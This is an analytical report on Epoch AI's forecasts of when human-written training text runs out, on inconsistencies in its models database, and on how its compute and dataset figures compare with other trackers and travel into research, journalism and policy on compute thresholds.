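Training a larger model takes more data as well as more chips. For language models, that data is mostly text that people have written and put online. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that good-quality text would run out around 2024. In 2024, they moved the date to about 2028.

### How Epoch AI measures the stock

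Epoch AI counts the stock of training data in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually turns a common word into one token and a rare word into several. Epoch AI ran three tokenizers on the same 1,000 web pages and got averages of 621 to 653 tokens per page, so the choice of tokenizer has little effect on the count for such text.

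The 2024 calculation starts with the web pages in Google's search index. Google doesn't publish how many there are, so the team estimated the number from word frequencies:

1. They measured how common different words are in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages.
2. They chose 100 words, ranging from very common to rare.
3. They looked up how many results Google reports for each word, and worked out how big the index must be to produce that many.

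For example, if a word appears on one page in a million and Google reports 250,000 results, the index has about 250 billion pages. That was the median estimate, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough, since Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface the team used.

The team estimated that these pages contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, then adjusted for quality and repeated use. Much web text is too low in quality to train on, but models can train on the same text several times without much loss, so each good token counts more than once.

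| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion | 250 billion, or 510 trillion tokens |
| Share good enough to train on | 10 to 40% | 20% |
| Gain from repeated use | 2 to 5 times | 3.2 times |
| Effective stock | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |

The midpoints for quality (0.2) and repetition (3.2) are geometric means of their ranges. Multiplying 510 trillion by both gives about 330 trillion, close to Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion. The number of web pages is the largest source of uncertainty.

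The stock excludes private text. Epoch AI estimates that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, and that Meta's messaging apps added 165 trillion in 2020. Developers are unlikely to use such text at scale, because of legal obstacles and because competing companies control it. Even if they could use all the text behind logins on the web, Epoch AI thinks it would delay the shortage by only a couple of years.

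### When the curves cross

Epoch AI assumes that the text people add each year is proportional to the number of internet users:

new text per year ∝ world population × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (year − 2016)))

The second factor is the share of people online, which reaches half in 2016. By this formula, the stock was growing about 8% a year in 2024. That may be too high, because Google's index hasn't grown steadily over the past decade. The reason may be that old pages disappear or that Google limits the index's size.

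The largest training sets were growing much faster, at 2.4 times a year from about 10 trillion tokens. The time until they use up the stock is:

years = ln(*S* / *D*) / ln(*g* / *s*)

Here *S* is the stock, *D* is the largest training set, and *s* and *g* are their respective yearly growth factors. With *S* = 300 trillion, *D* = 10 trillion, *g* = 2.4 and *s* = 1.08, the result is 3.40 / 0.80, or 4.3 years from the start of 2024. The largest training set would then equal the stock in spring 2028. The table shows the result when one input changes at a time.

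| Change | Crossing |
|---|---|
| None | Spring 2028 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | Late 2026 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | Late 2029 |
| Training sets grow 1.7 times a year | Mid-2031 |
| Training sets grow 3.7 times a year | Late 2026 |

A tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only three years, because training sets grow tenfold in less than that. The growth rate matters more, and Epoch AI has published several estimates of it. The slowest in the table is from the 2022 paper, and the fastest is from Epoch AI's page on dataset trends. Epoch AI's published forecast, an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, covers all these dates.

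The forecast also uses a projection based on training compute. At a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training such a model on *D* tokens takes about 0.3 × *D*² FLOP. If training compute grows about 5 times a year, training sets therefore need to grow only about 2.2 times a year. By 2028 the stock would be about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

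Many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Meta used 214 for Llama 3-70B. Epoch AI calculated that using five times the usual ratio would bring forward the date when training data runs out to 2027, and using a hundred times the ratio would bring it forward to 2025.

### Why the forecast moved

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
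|---|---|---|
| Good-quality stock | 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17), about 12 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens (100 to 1,000), counting repeated use |
| Largest training sets | 2 trillion words | About 10 trillion tokens |
| Growth of training sets | 1.7 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| Median date | Mid-2024 | 2028 |

In 2022, Epoch AI defined good text by what developers were using, which was about half web pages and half books, papers, news and code. The team estimated the number of words in digital books, scientific papers and public code, assumed these would make up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, and scaled up the word count accordingly.

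Two results from 2023 undermined this approach. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than the curated sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Other researchers found that models could train on the same data several times, which Epoch AI says raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

Faster growth in training sets partly offset the larger stock. If training sets had still been growing 1.7 times a year, the larger stock would have lasted until about 2031. The new stock estimate alone therefore delayed the date by more than the net change of four years.

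The size of the revision also depends on which date from the 2022 version is used. The abstract gives "likely before 2026", the key findings give 2023 to 2027, and the results table gives medians in 2024. A simple calculation from the paper's own inputs gives late 2025. The paper also included a separate forecast that text of any quality would run out between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 version replaced both forecasts with one.

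According to *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024), Stanford's AI Index still gave Epoch AI's earlier date in April 2024, although the leader of the Epoch AI study no longer expected a real shortage before the end of the decade.

### How the models database records dataset size

The models database has a field for the size of each model's training data. It counts each unique item once, however many times the model trains on it. The units depend on the type of model. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists images for vision models and timesteps for game-playing ones, and includes a warning that the numbers are comparable only within one domain.

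Even among language models, dataset sizes are not all in the same unit. Our World in Data gives the unit as tokens in one place and words in another. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, an unsigned set of working rules that match some of the older entries, recommends words because different tokenizers split text differently. Its example is GPT-3, whose 499 billion tokens convert to 374 billion words at 0.75 words per token. Epoch AI's table lists the word count for GPT-3, but most recent entries are in tokens.

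The table uses both words and tokens for Llama 2. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on the same 2 trillion tokens, but the table lists 1.5 trillion for the first and 2.0 trillion for the second. The two figures differ by exactly the conversion factor from tokens to words. Epoch AI revised its rules for estimating dataset sizes in June 2024, but its changelog doesn't describe the changes.

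Mixing words and tokens changes a figure by only a third, about as much as training sets grow in four months. Other differences between units are much larger. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, appears in the same column with 400 million image-text pairs. Translation models are also hard to compare, because *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* recommends words in one place and sentence pairs in another. Its example of an English speech model trained on 11,940 hours of recordings uses a speaking rate 60 times too high, which gives 9.8 billion words instead of about 160 million.

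### The largest known training sets

The largest training set in Epoch AI's table, whose entries end in August 2025, is 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This figure is doubtful, because the table lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day. Epoch's staff probably inferred the larger number from chip-hours, since it is about what the operation-counting formula gives when solved for tokens using the model's compute. If they overestimated how heavily the chips were used, the real training set was smaller.

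The next largest is 36 trillion tokens, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. That is 2.4 times the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier, so growth until then matched the forecast. If that trend continued, the record would reach nearly 150 trillion by December 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, used just over 32 trillion. Known training sets therefore seem to have stopped growing, although nobody outside the leading American companies knows how much data those companies use.

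Without counting repeated use, the good text on the indexed web comes to about 100 trillion tokens, so Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion was already about a third that size. Comparing it with the stock of 300 trillion makes text look more plentiful than it is, because the stock includes repeated use and the dataset field doesn't.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have estimated the stock of training data again since 2024. *AI in 2030*, its September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, still gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The report projects that the largest training runs will use the whole stock before 2030 if trends continue.

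### Images, video and generated text

The same report has a section titled "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". It argues that developers can use images and video, or have models generate new data.

The amount of training data that images and video would add depends on how many tokens each image counts as. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the internet had about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text on the indexed web. But some models use 1,024 tokens per image, while an estimate based on the information in an image gives only about three. Allowing for growth and repeated use by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that all types of data together would provide 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

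The 2024 paper on text assumed 30 tokens per second of video and concluded that images and video would not change its forecast much. Its figure of 100 trillion tokens for YouTube video looks too low. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, which comes to 300 trillion tokens over ten years. Correcting this would raise the paper's estimate for all online video from about one quadrillion tokens to about four quadrillion.

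A large volume of images and video helps only if it improves the skills that developers care about. Epoch AI noted that models still did worse on simple questions about pictures than on comparable questions about text, and it was unsure whether developers would keep adding image and video data.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, has no fixed stock, but producing it takes compute. Epoch AI considered a model that writes training data for a successor with ten times its training compute. To make the data good enough, the model reasons step by step, generating about ten tokens for each one kept. It has about a third as many parameters as its successor, so producing each kept token takes 2 × 10 / √10, or about 6.3, FLOP per parameter of the successor. Training on that token takes 6. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed, which developers could afford.

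It is less clear whether generated data would be good enough. Models trained heavily on generated text can get worse, a problem called model collapse. Generated data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning uses synthetic data in these areas. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning training started with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. The shift to this kind of training may explain why known training sets have stopped growing while models have kept improving.

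### Is a count of tokens the right limit?

One objection to Epoch AI's forecast is that the amount of text matters less than what a model can learn from it. The change in Epoch AI's own estimate supports this, since most of the change came from learning how to use web text better. Patel and Han's finding that better datasets alone made training far more efficient also supports it.

Running out of text also wouldn't stop progress at once. In the scaling law that Epoch AI uses, a model's avoidable error has two parts:

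error = *A* × *N*^(−*a*) + *B* × *D*^(−*b*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With *D* fixed, adding parameters shrinks only the first term, so progress slows and then stops. Epoch AI calculated that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, making models larger could still improve them as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited data. That improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, enough for three to six more years of slowing progress.

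Epoch AI doubts that copyright will remove much text from the stock of training data, because few individual authors can sue and large publishers can sell licences. But it could remove a disproportionate share of books and reputable journalism, which are among the best sources, and a token count would not reflect that loss of quality.

The estimate is still useful because models have learned most of their general knowledge from text, and it has not yet been shown that synthetic data can replace text. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. If all that compute went to pretraining, it would require about 32 times as much data, or over 1,000 trillion tokens with Qwen3's training data as the baseline. Text alone probably couldn't supply that, so the forecast that scaling continues to 2030 depends on images, video or synthetic data.

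Evidence from 2026 favours Epoch AI's view that a shortage of data won't stop scaling soon. OpenAI's base models improved faster that year, which would be surprising if the company were short of useful data, although better algorithms may explain part of the change. Epoch AI expects the most valuable data to become hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and specialist data for particular uses. None of its databases counts how much of either kind exists.

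## How do other public trackers differ from Epoch AI's?

Several other projects publish lists of AI models, chips or data centres. Most cover less than Epoch AI does, and none of the main ones offers free estimates of training compute for closed models. They can still help check Epoch AI's figures if they used different sources.

### The main alternatives

Stanford University researchers launched Ecosystem Graphs in March 2023 to map which products depend on which AI models, and which models depend on which datasets. A reader can trace Microsoft's Bing search back to GPT-4, for instance, which Epoch AI's table doesn't allow. By 2024 it had 568 entries, made up of 112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, *Ecosystem Graphs*, 2024). The team adds anything that is socially prominent, has outsized impact or represents a wider class, and for this last reason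 includes at least one music model. They admit that judging social prominence is subjective, and they take requests. South Korean officials contacted them to improve the coverage of Korean models that English-language media had missed.

The Stanford team records published facts and doesn't estimate missing ones. If a figure must exist but nobody can find it, such as a model's training emissions, they enter "Unknown". If something may not exist, such as a document describing the model, they enter "None". Epoch AI usually leaves the cell empty in both cases.

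The team updated Ecosystem Graphs weekly in 2024. Code Maven's *stanford-crfm*, a list of the group's public code that seems to date from mid-October 2024, shows a change on 10 October. It is unclear whether the updates have continued.

Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst, maintains the *Models Table*, which covers more than 800 language models. Unlike the Stanford team, he estimates what developers don't disclose. Thompson (2026) says he considers prices, test scores, the developer's supply of chips and comparisons with open models, and that laboratories also privately tell him things he can't publish. He prints his estimates in italics. His compute figures and confidence grades are only in a paid version, and *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)* forbids customers to share the raw contents of its private columns, so outsiders can't easily check them.

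Thompson's main evidence for his method is that he put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters each, and Elon Musk confirmed both figures in November 2025. These count as one correct estimate, because the two models share a base. Thompson also gives 3 trillion for GPT-5, four of its successors and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have been his standard guess for a leading model of the time.

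Hugging Face is the largest record of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads there between June 2020 and August 2025. The count includes a huge number of minor variants because anyone can upload a model, but the download figures show what people use, which Epoch AI's compute data can't. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a newer project, a set of 792 open models from the last two years, hand-picked from a few thousand that the newsletter's staff follow.

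Two other trackers cover hardware. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed at solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Operators run the test and submit the results, but many companies with large AI clusters don't, so the list omits much of what Epoch AI counts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates the electricity that data centres use. Its data file, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), gives installed capacity, overheads, average load and consumption by region.

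| Tracker | What it counts | What gets in | Where the numbers come from | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's models database | 3,731 models of all kinds | Any documented, trained model, with a notable subset | Published figures and staff estimates | Daily file; major models within about two weeks |
| Ecosystem Graphs (Stanford) | 568 models, datasets and applications in 2024 | Prominent, influential or representative | Published figures only | Weekly in 2024, current status unclear |
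| *Models Table* (Thompson) | Over 800 language models | Thompson's judgement | Published figures and his estimates | On launch day; active in 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 851,000 open models by August 2025 | Whatever users upload | Uploaders' descriptions and download logs | Continuous |
| Artifacts Hub (Interconnects) | 792 open models | Hand-picked | Hugging Face data and staff analysis | New |
| TOP500 | The 500 fastest supercomputers submitted | Speed on one test | Operators' measurements | Every June and November |
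| IEA | Data centre power and electricity | All data centres, AI or not | Modelling, with satellite tracking of AI sites | Data file last updated in April 2026 |

The EU's official list of systemic-risk models will not replace any of these, because it need not include compute.

### Training compute of one model

The first version of Stanford's *Ecosystem Graphs* paper (2023) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure, but both teams took it from OpenAI, so the match doesn't independently confirm it. The Stanford team listed GPT-4's training compute as "unknown", while Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

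Two separate estimates exist for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without saying how many tokens it had trained them on. Thompson lists 5.1 billion active parameters for the first and 3.6 billion for the second. The standard formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, then gives:

| | Epoch AI | Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, tokens | 150 trillion | 30 trillion |
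| gpt-oss-120b, compute | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| gpt-oss-20b, tokens | 23 trillion | 13 trillion |
| gpt-oss-20b, compute | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

The two estimates for the larger model differ by a factor of five, more than Epoch AI's Confident rating allows. Epoch AI's staff probably worked backwards from chip-hours. Thompson starts from a typical ratio of tokens to parameters and adjusts it using what the developer has said. His figures for the two models seem more plausible as a pair, since developers often train models in the same family on similar data. But if he is right, OpenAI's chips did only about a fifth of the useful arithmetic that Epoch AI assumed. That could happen if much of the chip time went to reinforcement learning, which tends to leave chips idle. The true figure could easily lie between the two estimates.

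### Models per country

Stanford University's annual AI Index report counts notable models by country, using Epoch AI's data. The 2026 figures are in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Thompson doesn't publish a count by country, but readers can make one by sorting the roughly 240 models he lists for 2025 by the developer's home country.

| Source | United States | China | What it counts |
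|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, full chapter | 50 | 30 | Notable models of 2025 in Epoch AI's data on 12 February 2026 |
| Stanford HAI, web page for the same chapter | 59 | 35 | The same, without a date |
| *Models Table* | About 120 | About 80 | Language models of 2025 |

Thompson's totals are more than twice as high because he doesn't require a model to be notable. The ratios are closer, with about 1.7 American models for each Chinese one in Epoch AI's data and 1.5 in Thompson's. Thompson counts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, as American. Assigning its 27 models to Britain would cut his American total to about 95 and the ratio to 1.2. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count more than once.

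The web page and the full chapter probably differ because their figures come from different dates. Epoch AI's staff keep adding models from past years, so the count for 2025 was bound to rise after February. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the higher figures.

The same back-filling leads to opposite claims about the trend. The Next Web (2026) reported that America's count had grown modestly since the year before, while Stanford HAI reported a decline in every major region. A year earlier, according to a summary by Fudan University, the American count for 2024 was 40, which is lower than the 50 counted for 2025. But by 2026 Epoch AI had added more models from 2024, so 2025 was compared with a higher count. A few late additions could also reverse the worldwide decline, since the total fell only from 98 to 95 among models whose form of release Epoch AI had recorded.

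MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reports a much larger figure, with new American models growing to close to 2,000 in 2025. However, the chart behind this figure is cumulative and apparently includes models that aren't notable.

### Power for AI data centres

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, from Epoch AI's data | 29.6 gigawatts | Capacity needed for all AI chips delivered by the end of 2025 |
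| Romeo Dean's forecast | 15 gigawatts | The same, as projected in April 2025 |
| IEA | About 170 terawatt-hours, or 19 gigawatts on average | Electricity that AI-focused data centres used during 2025 |

The second row comes from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which he wrote for the scenario *AI 2027*. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Stanford HAI's 17.1 million, so the number of chips doesn't explain why his power figure is half as large. Stanford HAI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, which gives 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 in Dean's figures. The chips alone take about 0.7 kilowatts in Stanford HAI's data, so Dean either allowed very little power for everything else or expected much more efficient chips.

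Stanford HAI's figure is probably too low for the date it covers. Its chart shows 3.9 million H100-equivalents added in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, presumably because some companies had not yet reported their sales. Epoch AI now estimates about 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, which would need about 35 gigawatts at the same power per chip.

The IEA's figure takes some working out. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 terawatt-hours for all data centres in 2025 and 950 for 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation of the same research, shows use by AI-focused data centres tripling over that period and conventional use growing by 40%. If *A* is the AI-focused part in 2025:

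3 × *A* + 1.4 × (485 − *A*) = 950

This gives *A* ≈ 170 terawatt-hours. Rounding in the two growth rates could move it to anywhere from about 140 to 200.

The quarterly figures for chip capacity in Stanford HAI's chart average about 22 gigawatts for 2025. Data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity, so those chips would have used 116 to 155 terawatt-hours, which is reasonably close to the IEA's figure.

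The agreement is partly luck, because the two sources differ widely on growth. The IEA says that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, which implies about 113 terawatt-hours in 2024, while the chip data imply only 42 to 56. One reason is that Epoch AI's sales data omit older chips that were still running, because the data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other designers. Dean's estimates suggest that this omission matters. He puts the stock of chips at the end of 2023 at 4 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.6 million in Epoch AI's data. The two nearly agree on chips added during 2024, at about 5 million each.

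Counting buildings is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it treats a small server hall the same as a gigawatt campus. Stanford HAI, citing the directory Cloudscene, reports 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, while Everlyn and colleagues found more than 1,000 in China.

### Shared sources

Epoch AI's staff found some of the models in their database through other trackers, including Ecosystem Graphs, AI Tracker, the Akronomikon, Thompson's table and Hugging Face, whose maintainers Owen and Rahman thank in their documentation of the database. AI Tracker and the Akronomikon now matter mainly as sources for Epoch AI's database. Taking model names from another list doesn't make Epoch AI's compute estimates depend on it, but the lists can omit the same models. A model's absence from both Epoch AI's database and Thompson's table is therefore weak evidence that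 it doesn't matter.

Epoch AI's staff sometimes borrowed more than names from other trackers. In February 2024 they added a column marking which models were foundation models, based on the Stanford list. Any label that still depends on that list is only as current as the list.

Thompson in turn uses Epoch AI to check his own work. He notes that Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, also estimated that OpenAI's o1 has about 200 billion parameters. Thompson describes a factor of two as Epoch AI's usual margin of error, but Erdil gave that margin as a caveat about one estimate, and the narrowest confidence rating in Epoch AI's database allows a factor of three.

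A different method contradicts both of them on o1. Bojie Li of Pine AI asked models obscure factual questions, on the theory that a model needs parameters to store facts. Li fitted a curve to 89 open models of known size and used it to estimate the size of closed ones. According to Thompson's summary, the result for o1 was 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 10.3 trillion. Thompson highlights four models on which he and Li roughly agree. But 21 of Li's models also appear with a figure in Thompson's public table, and seven of those figures fall outside Li's intervals. If both were right, only about two should.

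Li's method has problems too. It gives GPT-4o 720 billion parameters, about a fifth of its figure for o1, although OpenAI may well have built o1 on GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering may help a model recall more facts, which would make it look larger. So o1's size is still uncertain, and the agreement between Thompson and Erdil is weaker evidence of its size than it seemed.

Dean's forecast also takes its rate of chip improvement, 1.35 times a year, from Epoch AI. He notes that his figures for the chips owned by Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon fall in the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. The top of each range is about four times the bottom, so this agreement is only a weak check on his figures.

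One comparison between Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates is more convincing because they rely on different kinds of evidence, which makes a shared mistake less likely. Dean used reports of OpenAI's costs to estimate that the company had access to about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI later used the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed to estimate 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It also found that the total had been growing about fourfold a year, which implies roughly 430,000 at the end of 2024.

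How much a second estimate adds can be put in numbers. Suppose two estimates of a model's compute each deserve a Likely rating, meaning a factor of ten either way. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, averaging them on a logarithmic scale multiplies the width of the interval by:

√((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

If the two estimates have independent errors (*ρ* = 0), the factor of ten shrinks to about five. If both come largely from the same news reports and *ρ* is 0.8, it shrinks only to about nine, so a reader who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

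### One reference or several?

The main argument for a single well-kept reference is that it saves labour. Bommasani and colleagues counted more than 50 new models, datasets and applications in one week of May 2024, and warned that their efforts would become increasingly insufficient. Britain's competition regulator had planned to build its own database of foundation models, but in 2023 it used Ecosystem Graphs instead, and found that developers had released 42% of the tracked models with open weights. A single reference would also apply one set of definitions, which would reduce conflicting counts like the 50, 59 and 120 American models above. Epoch AI is the obvious candidate, since it has paid staff, a free licence and the widest coverage.

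Errors are easier to spot when readers can compare several trackers. Thompson's figure of 30 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b is only an estimate, but it gives readers a reason to question Epoch AI's figure of 150 trillion. Other trackers also do some things better. Ecosystem Graphs stores its data on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so anyone can see who changed an entry and when, whereas Epoch AI's changelog doesn't cover individual estimates. Trackers with different inclusion rules can help answer questions that Epoch AI's database wasn't designed to answer, such as which open models people download.

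One reference is probably enough for published facts such as release dates and disclosed parameter counts. For closed models, a second estimate is worthwhile if it uses different evidence, such as Li's factual questions or Dean's cost reports. Another list compiled from the same news reports would add very little.

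## How do the figures reach research, the press and policy, and what gets lost on the way?

Many readers see Epoch AI's figures second-hand, in a chart, a university report or a news story. Writers who need the training compute of a closed model have little choice but to use Epoch AI's estimates, because no other main tracker publishes them for free. Epoch AI also makes its data easy to reuse by updating the file every day, supplying three lines of code that load it into a script, and licensing it for commercial use. GDELT Cloud, for example, offers the notable-model list in its *AI models catalog* to customers on two of its paid plans.

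Copies of the data show it as it was on the day they were made, and they often omit the documentation. Even the database size a writer reports depends on which page they copy from. Epoch AI put it at over 3,500 models in July 2026, but a month earlier the overview of its documentation still described over two thousand, and in September a plain-text summary of the website still listed 3,200+.

### Our World in Data

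Our World in Data, which publishes free charts on global problems, has built several from Epoch's models database. In April 2026, its *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) plotted notable models by date and field. On accuracy, the staff wrote only that the figures came from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty". They left out Epoch's confidence ratings, so readers couldn't tell a developer's published figure from a guess about a closed model.

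By December, Our World in Data had a much better version, *Notable AI models*, which explains the three ratings as 90% intervals and uses colour to separate figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. When Epoch AI lists several methods for a figure, Our World in Data counts it as reported if "Reported" is among them. It counts all other figures as estimated, even those for which Epoch AI has not recorded any method.

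The new notes also include Epoch AI's fuller description of the ratings. A detailed leak about the number of chips can support a Likely estimate, while a guess based on models of similar ability is Speculative. By that description, the GPT-4 estimate should be Likely because it comes from reports about the model's chips, but Epoch AI's documentation uses it as the example of a Speculative estimate.

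The dates on these charts are confusing. The December chart was labelled "Last updated March 12, 2025", but Our World in Data downloaded the data 20 months later, on 26 November 2026. The April chart had the same label and used data from 7 March 2026, so it was nearly six weeks behind. That delay matters little for the shape of the trend, because the notable list grew by about 3% over a similar period, judging by two copies that other users downloaded that spring.

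Our World in Data's country chart, *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), is harder to read. Its subtitle assigns each model to the location of its authors' primary organisation, but according to the processing notes, a model with authors at institutions in several countries counts once for each country, so the country totals can add up to more than the number of models. The notes include Epoch AI's warning that its staff may have missed secretive models.

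Headlines leave out more qualifications than notes do. Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* refers to AI systems in general in its title, and explains only in the text that the chart counts systems that Epoch AI's researchers consider notable. The conclusion is probably right anyway, since language models are also the largest group in the full database. But a count of notable models depends partly on which models Epoch AI's staff noticed.

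### Stanford's AI Index

The AI Index takes its yearly counts of notable models, such as the 50 American and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, from a snapshot of Epoch AI's data. Because the report is annual, the snapshot stays in circulation for a year while the database changes. Epoch AI's notable list grew from 981 models in a copy described in March 2026 to 1,128 in late November, and some of the additions were older models.

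Epoch AI and the AI Index also worked together on the 2024 study of training costs. Four of its six authors were from Epoch AI, and the other two, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, worked on the AI Index. A journalist who finds similar training costs in both places is therefore seeing the same estimate twice, so the AI Index does not confirm Epoch AI's figure.

News outlets then copy from the AI Index, and this extra step led The Next Web and Stanford to report opposite trends in the American count.

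### Research, the press and official reports

Researchers mostly use the data file itself, so they get the confidence ratings and notes. Kumar and Manning's forecast of models above the legal thresholds and Lohn's study of the slowdown in scaling both started from the file. A smaller project shows good practice. Its *Data Dictionary* records that the researchers downloaded the notable-model file on 2 May 2026, kept the raw copy, and found 1,011 rows. They converted the ratings into high, medium and low quality. They wrote that there is "no neutral definition" of a frontier model, and compared three definitions with Epoch AI's own label.

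Journalists cite Epoch AI's data and interview its staff. Epoch AI lists The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* among the publications that featured its data. For its article on the missing giant models, Transformer interviewed Josh You, an Epoch AI data analyst, about what OpenAI had expected from GPT-4.5. The interview at least gave him a chance to explain how sure he was.

The European Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the AI Act should use compute. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, is one of the study's four authors. The Commission presents it as an external study that does not necessarily reflect its position. Epoch AI also says the UK government cites its research.

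Investors use the data too. In April 2025 the investment firm BOND reported 252 large-scale multimodal models (models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images), up 1,150% in two years, and presented the rise as a sign of competition. BOND took the count from Our World in Data and kept the definition of large-scale, more than 10^23 FLOP, and a warning that some models may appear in more than one count. The headline figure is still easy to misread. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs only about $140,000, so many more models pass a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, whether or not more companies are competing at the top.

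### Did Epoch AI's work set the legal thresholds?

An unsigned wiki page titled Epoch AI, on a site called EA Crux Project, has a table of the institute's influence on policy that lists the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order as Epoch AI's contribution. The page offers no document to support this, and the primary texts don't support it either.

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, quotes the passage of the order that covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. The passage gives no source for either number. The drafters could have used Epoch AI's data to check that 10^26 was above the training compute of every known model, which was still true when Heim wrote in April 2024, but not to decide how far above it to set the threshold.

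The European threshold has a different history. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the European Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council shaped the rules on systemic risk, which negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 after heavy lobbying. Article 51 of the Act, as Heim quotes it, gives no source for the threshold of 10^25. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanation of its rules, says the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society, but only about future adjustments to the threshold.

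Indirect influence is quite plausible. The threshold of 10^25 is about half the usual estimate for GPT-4, so whoever chose it may well have had such an estimate in mind. However, Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 came from reports that were already public in 2023. Heim had worked on the 2022 dataset and discussed thresholds with governments and others for a year before he wrote his paper. But compute thresholds had many other supporters, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions scholars, AI laboratories and governments.

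There is better evidence that Epoch AI's data played a role in applying the thresholds than in setting them. Heim plotted both thresholds against the data and referred readers to the database for updates. Erben and colleagues published their study in 2025, after the Act had become law, so it could affect a revision but not the original number. In its summary, Epoch AI mentions citations by policy institutions but does not claim to have set a threshold.

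The wiki page also has a simpler error, which is that its two figures for compute growth are inconsistent. It reports that compute doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022 and grew about 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2022. Doubling every six months for ten years would be 20 doublings, or about a million-fold growth, whereas 10,000-fold growth would mean doubling only about every nine months.

### "44x" a year

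In early May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions, a firm that publishes briefings on AI compliance, reported that frontier training compute had grown about 44-fold a year since 2023. Its *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) called this a structural break from the 3.8-fold annual growth of 2010 to 2022. The firm credited Epoch AI but noted that it had no working link to the source. Epoch AI's own figures were 4.4-fold a year for notable models over the long run and 5-fold for frontier language models.

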